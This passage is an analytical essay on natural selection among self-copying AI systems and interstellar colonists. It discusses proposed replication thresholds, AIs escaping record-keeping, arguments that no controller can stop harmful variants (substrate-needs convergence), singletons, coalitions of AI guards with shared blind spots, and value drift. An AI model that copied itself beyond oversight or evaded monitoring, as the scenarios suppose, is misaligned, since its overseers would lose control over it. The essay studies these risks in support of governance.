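Similar personas could also appear without any copying. Chatbots trained on much the same text might respond similarly to lonely or mystically inclined users, which would be attraction in Sperber's sense. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare conversations that start with a shared prompt to conversations that don't. If the persona appeared in 30% of the first group and 25% of the second, the prompt would account for only five percentage points. They would also have to change a detail of the prompt and see whether later users' versions kept it.

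### Measuring when a system becomes evolvable

In their July 2026 letter, Rana and Singh propose assessing the whole agent rather than only the model inside it, and would have regulators ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs, and can combine these revisions with updates to the model. A regulator who checked only the original model would miss these changes.

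Their criteria give different answers for the systems that researchers have built so far:

| System | Does it start its own copies? | Do changes persist in later copies? | What selects among the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Competition for memory and processing time |
| AI that copies itself exactly | Yes, in tests | No | Nothing, if all copies are the same |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No, a fixed program does | Yes | Benchmarks that people chose |
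| Shared chatbot personas | No, users do | Unknown | Users, mostly without planning to |

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but mostly offer a list of properties to check and actions to forbid. A natural measure would be the average number of further working copies that each copy starts without human approval. If it were 0.5, then 100 copies would start 50 more, those would start 25, and the line would soon die out, after about 200 copies in all. If it were 1.1, the 100 would become almost 12,000 after 50 generations.

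Assessors would also need to know how reliably changes persist. If some offspring lose a change, it will spread only if copies that have it reproduce fast enough to make up for the loss. For example, if 10% of their offspring lose it, they need over 11% more offspring than other copies. An agent whose developer wiped its memory every day might lose nearly all such changes, even if it could start new copies freely.

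An isolated test might underestimate both numbers, as Ofria's did when the organisms stopped reproducing in the test environment. Ofria got reliable results only by following real lineages. The records of descent that Rana and Singh propose would let assessors do the same, as long as the agents could not start copies outside the record-keeping system.

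## Whether selection would still operate in the far future

An AI that escaped the record-keepers would not have to spread much faster than other systems to become common in the end. Suppose one system in a million has a trait that lets it leave 1% more copies per generation. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so the trait reaches half the population after t generations, where

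1.01^t = 999,999

This gives about 1,390 generations, which would take almost 35,000 years if a generation lasted 25 years, as it does for people, but less than four years if it lasted a day. The change would be easy to miss for much of that time, because halfway through only one system in a thousand would have the trait.

| Extra copies per generation | Generations from one in a million to half | Time if a generation lasts a day |
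|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 5 months |
| 1% | 1,390 | 3.8 years |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 38 years |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 380 years |

Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over a billion generations, an advantage of one part in 70 million would be enough for a trait to spread from one in a million AIs to half of them. Given enough time, then, whatever spreads fastest would seem to become the most common, even if its advantage is tiny.

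The arithmetic depends on four assumptions:

- The advantage lasts. A trait that brings 1% more copies for ten generations and 10% fewer in the eleventh will decline, which is why Harris's lineage exponent measures long-run growth.
- Successors inherit the trait. If 1% of them lose it in each generation, the advantage disappears.
- Competition is open. An authority that fixed each variant's share of the available computers would stop the trait from spreading.
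- Nobody corrects it. Removing the trait from 1% of successors has the same effect as losing it by accident.

Luck also matters while a trait is rare. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a single new mutant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction. But the same small advantage could arise many times in a long future. Small advantages are the easiest to cancel, but someone has to keep cancelling them for as long as the population reproduces.

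### How valued traits could disappear

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to human values in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and sport for their own sake, probably because such tastes helped our ancestors survive and attract mates. Bostrom saw no guarantee that these tastes would keep helping. If minds ran on computers and people could copy and edit them, the most competitive minds might do nothing but dull, repetitive work.

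He also described a bleaker outcome, in which minds running on computers might replace their own planning or memory with specialist programs that did the job better. Each replacement could make sense by itself, but a long series of them might leave a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody was conscious.

Suppose two AI agents each earn 10% a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half its income on music and friends. If they start with equal wealth, the second agent will own less than 1% of their combined wealth after a century. But it will be about 130 times richer than when it started, so a shrinking share is not always a loss. It becomes a loss when land, energy or computing power runs out and one agent can grow only by taking from another.

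In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the researcher Guive Assadi cites bad changes in the past as reasons to worry about the future. Farming may be one of them. Many early farmers seem to have been shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, but farming fed more people per square mile, so farmers came to outnumber their neighbours whether or not anyone preferred the result.

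### The race between colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks what competition would do to a civilisation that spread through space. He imagines colonists who send out small probes, or "seeds". A seed that reaches an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony that launches more seeds. The colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony makes its own decisions. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, partly because seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The first to arrive therefore keeps it.

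Eventually, the colonists at the frontier will come from the lineages that sustain the highest average speed. Even a small difference in speed can decide which lineages those are, because latecomers get nothing. Colonists who advanced 0.1% more slowly than their rivals would be 1,000 light-years behind after their rivals had traveled a million light-years, and would find every oasis already colonized.

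Life at the frontier would be extremely wasteful, since on average only one of all the seeds from an oasis would found a colony. Colonists would therefore devote a great deal of their resources to making seeds tougher. If a plain seed had a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the journey, a seed that could penetrate twice as far would have a one-in-a-million chance, so a million of these would produce as many survivors on average as a trillion plain ones. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson suggests that this could explain why we see no aliens, since a wave of colonists might leave behind large quiet regions full of unused resources.

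Hanson does not claim that his assumptions are the only reasonable ones, and the number of generations matters a great deal. Anders Sandberg points out in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas colonists who crossed very long distances in one flight would have few. Covering 10 billion light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes a billion generations. In hops of 100 million light-years it takes 100, and over 100 generations a 1% advantage in reproduction multiplies a variant's numbers relative to its rivals by only 2.7.

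Another condition for selection is that no authority restrains the colonists. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they mostly compete. In a 2003 mailing-list message, he wrote that nobody could take charge of evolution in the long run unless a single power controlled the universe.

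### Whether any system can control its own parts

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue that even unified control would fail to stop selection, an argument they call *substrate-needs convergence*. According to Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a single AI that ran the world would still be a population of parts, including chips, programs, mines and factories. The AI has to replace parts as they wear out, and it changes them as it learns. Some parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like themselves, and these will become more common whatever the AI intends.

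Suppose one version of the software that orders spare parts slightly overestimates how many its factory needs. Factories that use this version will grow a little faster than the others. If the AI copies the software of its largest factories, the error will spread, even though no part of the system has the goal of expanding.

Landry and Ellen think this would eventually kill everything alive. Making chips takes temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to people, and machines can work in conditions we could not survive, so selection among the parts would push the planet towards conditions that suit machines. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years.

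The argument that selection would continue depends on the limits of control. Any controller relies on sensors and models that leave things out. If it removes every harmful variant it detects, the ones it can't detect will multiply, much as resistant bacteria do after a course of antibiotics. Ellen's *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* adds that a controller would have to constrain the physical effects of its parts as well as what they compute.

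*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, divides the argument into nine steps. The decisive step is the claim that the control an AI would need to preserve its goals is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system". The summary gives reasons to find this plausible but does not prove it, and Ellen agrees that it is the main crux.

In the discussion that followed *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic objected that small errors need not add up, since engineers run complicated systems with low failure rates by building in backups that cancel errors out. Ellen replied that backups work well in aircraft, whose software is not constantly changing. Another defender pointed to the Boeing airliner that lost a panel in flight despite all of Boeing's checks. But that aircraft landed safely, and regulators grounded others like it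 until airlines had inspected them. The checks failed to prevent the error, but the grounding and inspections stopped it from spreading, which is all that controlling evolution requires.

A controller does not have to catch every copy, since removing 2% of a variant's copies in each generation would more than cancel a 1% advantage. A variant the controller never caught would spread, but to kill us it would have to change the world a great deal, and changes that large would be hard to miss. Ellen could reply that each change might look harmless alone, or that the AI might notice the damage but be unable to trace it to any particular part.

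Animal bodies face a similar problem, because cells that divide too freely become cancers. Elephants have far more cells than people but do not get more cancer, probably in part because they carry about twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while people carry one. So large systems can restrain their parts for a lifetime. However, elephants evolved their defences because animals with worse defences died and animals with better ones replaced them. An AI that ran the whole planet would have no rivals to replace it if its defences failed, so it would have to design adequate ones before it needed them.

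A critic of *The Control Problem*, another of Ellen's essays, offered India's cows as an example of lasting restraint. Hindus have refrained from eating them for many centuries, although they could use the meat. The critic also suggested that machines could build their factories elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen answered that some machines would stay on Earth, and that examples from human society are weak evidence about machinery that can sustain itself. That answer is fair, but Landry and Ellen still haven't demonstrated that lasting restraint is impossible. The critic concluded that they had shown at most a practical difficulty, which seems right.

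### How selection could end

If control is possible, a singleton could prevent the competition that Bostrom and Hanson describe. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making authority, such as a world government or a single AI. It could do this without banning all competition. In the example of the two investors, a tax of half the harder worker's income would keep their shares equal.

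Bostrom (2006) argues in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve, but that it could be good, bad or neutral. A cruel government today can lose a war or fall behind its neighbours. A singleton would have no rivals, so a bad one might last as long as a good one.

Hendrycks hopes for something looser in his "AI Leviathan", the coalition of AIs that would restrain selfish ones. He takes the idea from human prehistory. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whomever he likes. But early humans had weapons, which made strong men less of a threat to weak ones, and they banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*.

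AIs with different goals could form a coalition in the same way, since none of them would want another to take over. But power tends to concentrate, as wealth does, so one AI might still outgrow the others. The members might also all fail at once. If ten independent guards each had a 10% chance of missing an attack, the chance that all ten would miss it would be one in ten billion. If all ten were copies of the same model with the same blind spot, that chance would be 10%. Hendrycks wants engineers to prepare for such a coalition early, because the internet's designers left security until later, and people have been patching the internet ever since.

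Boudry and Friederich suggest that blind selection is already losing its importance. They cite a figure putting humans and their livestock at more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and people decide which livestock breed. Most children in rich countries now survive, so famine and disease have less effect on who has descendants. People also deliberately revise languages, laws and musical instruments that once developed without much planning. If human intelligence has done this much, they argue, a far greater intelligence should reduce the role of blind selection further. In their view, superintelligent AIs would surely prefer to design their own successors and might even manage the reproduction of wild animals. Boudry and Friederich call these ideas tentative.

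Their evidence from human populations is weaker than it looks. When nearly every child survives, selection depends more on differences in how many children people have. The Amish, a religious group in North America, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now because they have large families and most of their children stay in the church. Nobody planned this growth, even though each couple can plan its own family.

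The same could happen among superintelligent AIs. Each might design its successors carefully, but those whose designs spread fastest would still come to outnumber the rest. Intelligence lets an agent choose what its own lineage will be like, but the agents could control the makeup of the whole population only if they agreed with each other or one of them were in charge.

### Competing now and keeping one's values for later

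The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that selection might continue but do little harm. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at the same time. One cares only about expanding, and the other wants to fill the universe with happy people. The second can also expand as fast as possible, then create the happy people once no empty space is left.

Its probes would have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. They would already carry enormous amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might add a billionth to the data and slow the probes by a trillionth. That would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Random events such as collisions with dust would matter far more.

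With unlimited room to expand, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it.

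In 2013, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Evolution made animals pursue food and mates directly because they can't plan far enough ahead to pursue them for the sake of something else. Human parents also can't pass on their values reliably. He argued that AIs might be able to do both, and that selfish values would then have no selective advantage over kind ones.

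Christiano expects selection to favour patience instead. The investor who reinvested everything might have been saving for a thousand years of music, not working for the love of it. People who care mainly about their own next few decades would gradually lose influence to those who care about the next few thousand years. He thinks that people's long-term values are mostly decent, and that a future based on a mixture of them would be perhaps ten times worse, rather than a thousand times worse, than one based on his own values.

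But fanatics can be patient too. If every patient group grows equally fast, each will keep its initial share of resources, so kind people who start with 1% will still have 1%. Fanatics might even grow faster, because they are more willing to use violence and less hesitant. A fanatical group with 1% of resources that grew 1% faster per generation than everyone else would catch up with them after about 460 generations.

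The race also wastes resources, even if it leaves everyone's values intact. If two civilisations used up 60% of the reachable universe while racing each other and then shared the rest equally, each would have 20% left for what it cared about. If they had agreed not to race, each could have had 50%.

### Agreeing early and copying without drift

Such an agreement would be much easier to reach before the race began. Suppose a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light, and a patrol ship sets off after it a year later at 99.9%. The patrol would need 110 years to catch up, and by then the probe might have reached several stars and launched more probes. The equivalent on Earth would be releasing AIs that can copy themselves and pay for their own computers. Governments can still inspect the few companies that build the most capable models, but they could not inspect millions of copies in unknown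 locations.

An agreement would also have to last. Messages take about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so a central government could not supervise distant colonies. It would have to build the rules into the colonists before they left and rely on them to pass the rules on. Shulman's strategy also depends on instructions being passed on faithfully. During the race, selection would favor only speed, so nothing would remove probes that had lost their instructions to create happy people. In Hintze's experiments, facts that did not affect a model's reproduction slowly decayed. If one lineage in a thousand lost its instructions in each generation and never recovered them, 37% would still have them after 1,000 generations, but after 10,000 only about one in 22,000 would.

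Computers can prevent errors of this kind almost completely. Suppose a probe stores a million billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. A single copy would pick up about a billion errors between checks. If the probe kept three copies and corrected each bit by majority vote, about 3,000 errors would remain. With five copies, an error would remain in only about one check in a hundred. Hintze found that models which copied themselves exactly displaced those that could still change, so a race to reproduce might favour perfect copying.

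A value, however, is harder to preserve than a file. An AI that never changed could not invent a faster engine or cope with something its designers had not foreseen. An AI that learns or builds a more capable successor has to make sure that "happy people" still means the same thing to a mind that thinks differently. If each redesign had a 0.1% chance of changing the original goal, only 37% of lineages would still have it after 1,000 redesigns. For 90% of lineages to keep it through a million redesigns, the chance of a change would have to be about one in ten million per redesign.

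Perfect copying would also preserve any mistakes in the original values. If people in 1700 had been able to fix their descendants' values forever, many would have chosen values that allowed slavery. Shulman suggested that probes could carry an instruction to obey later messages from home, which would let people keep improving their values after the probes had left. The probes would then need a way to distinguish their senders' messages from a rival's.
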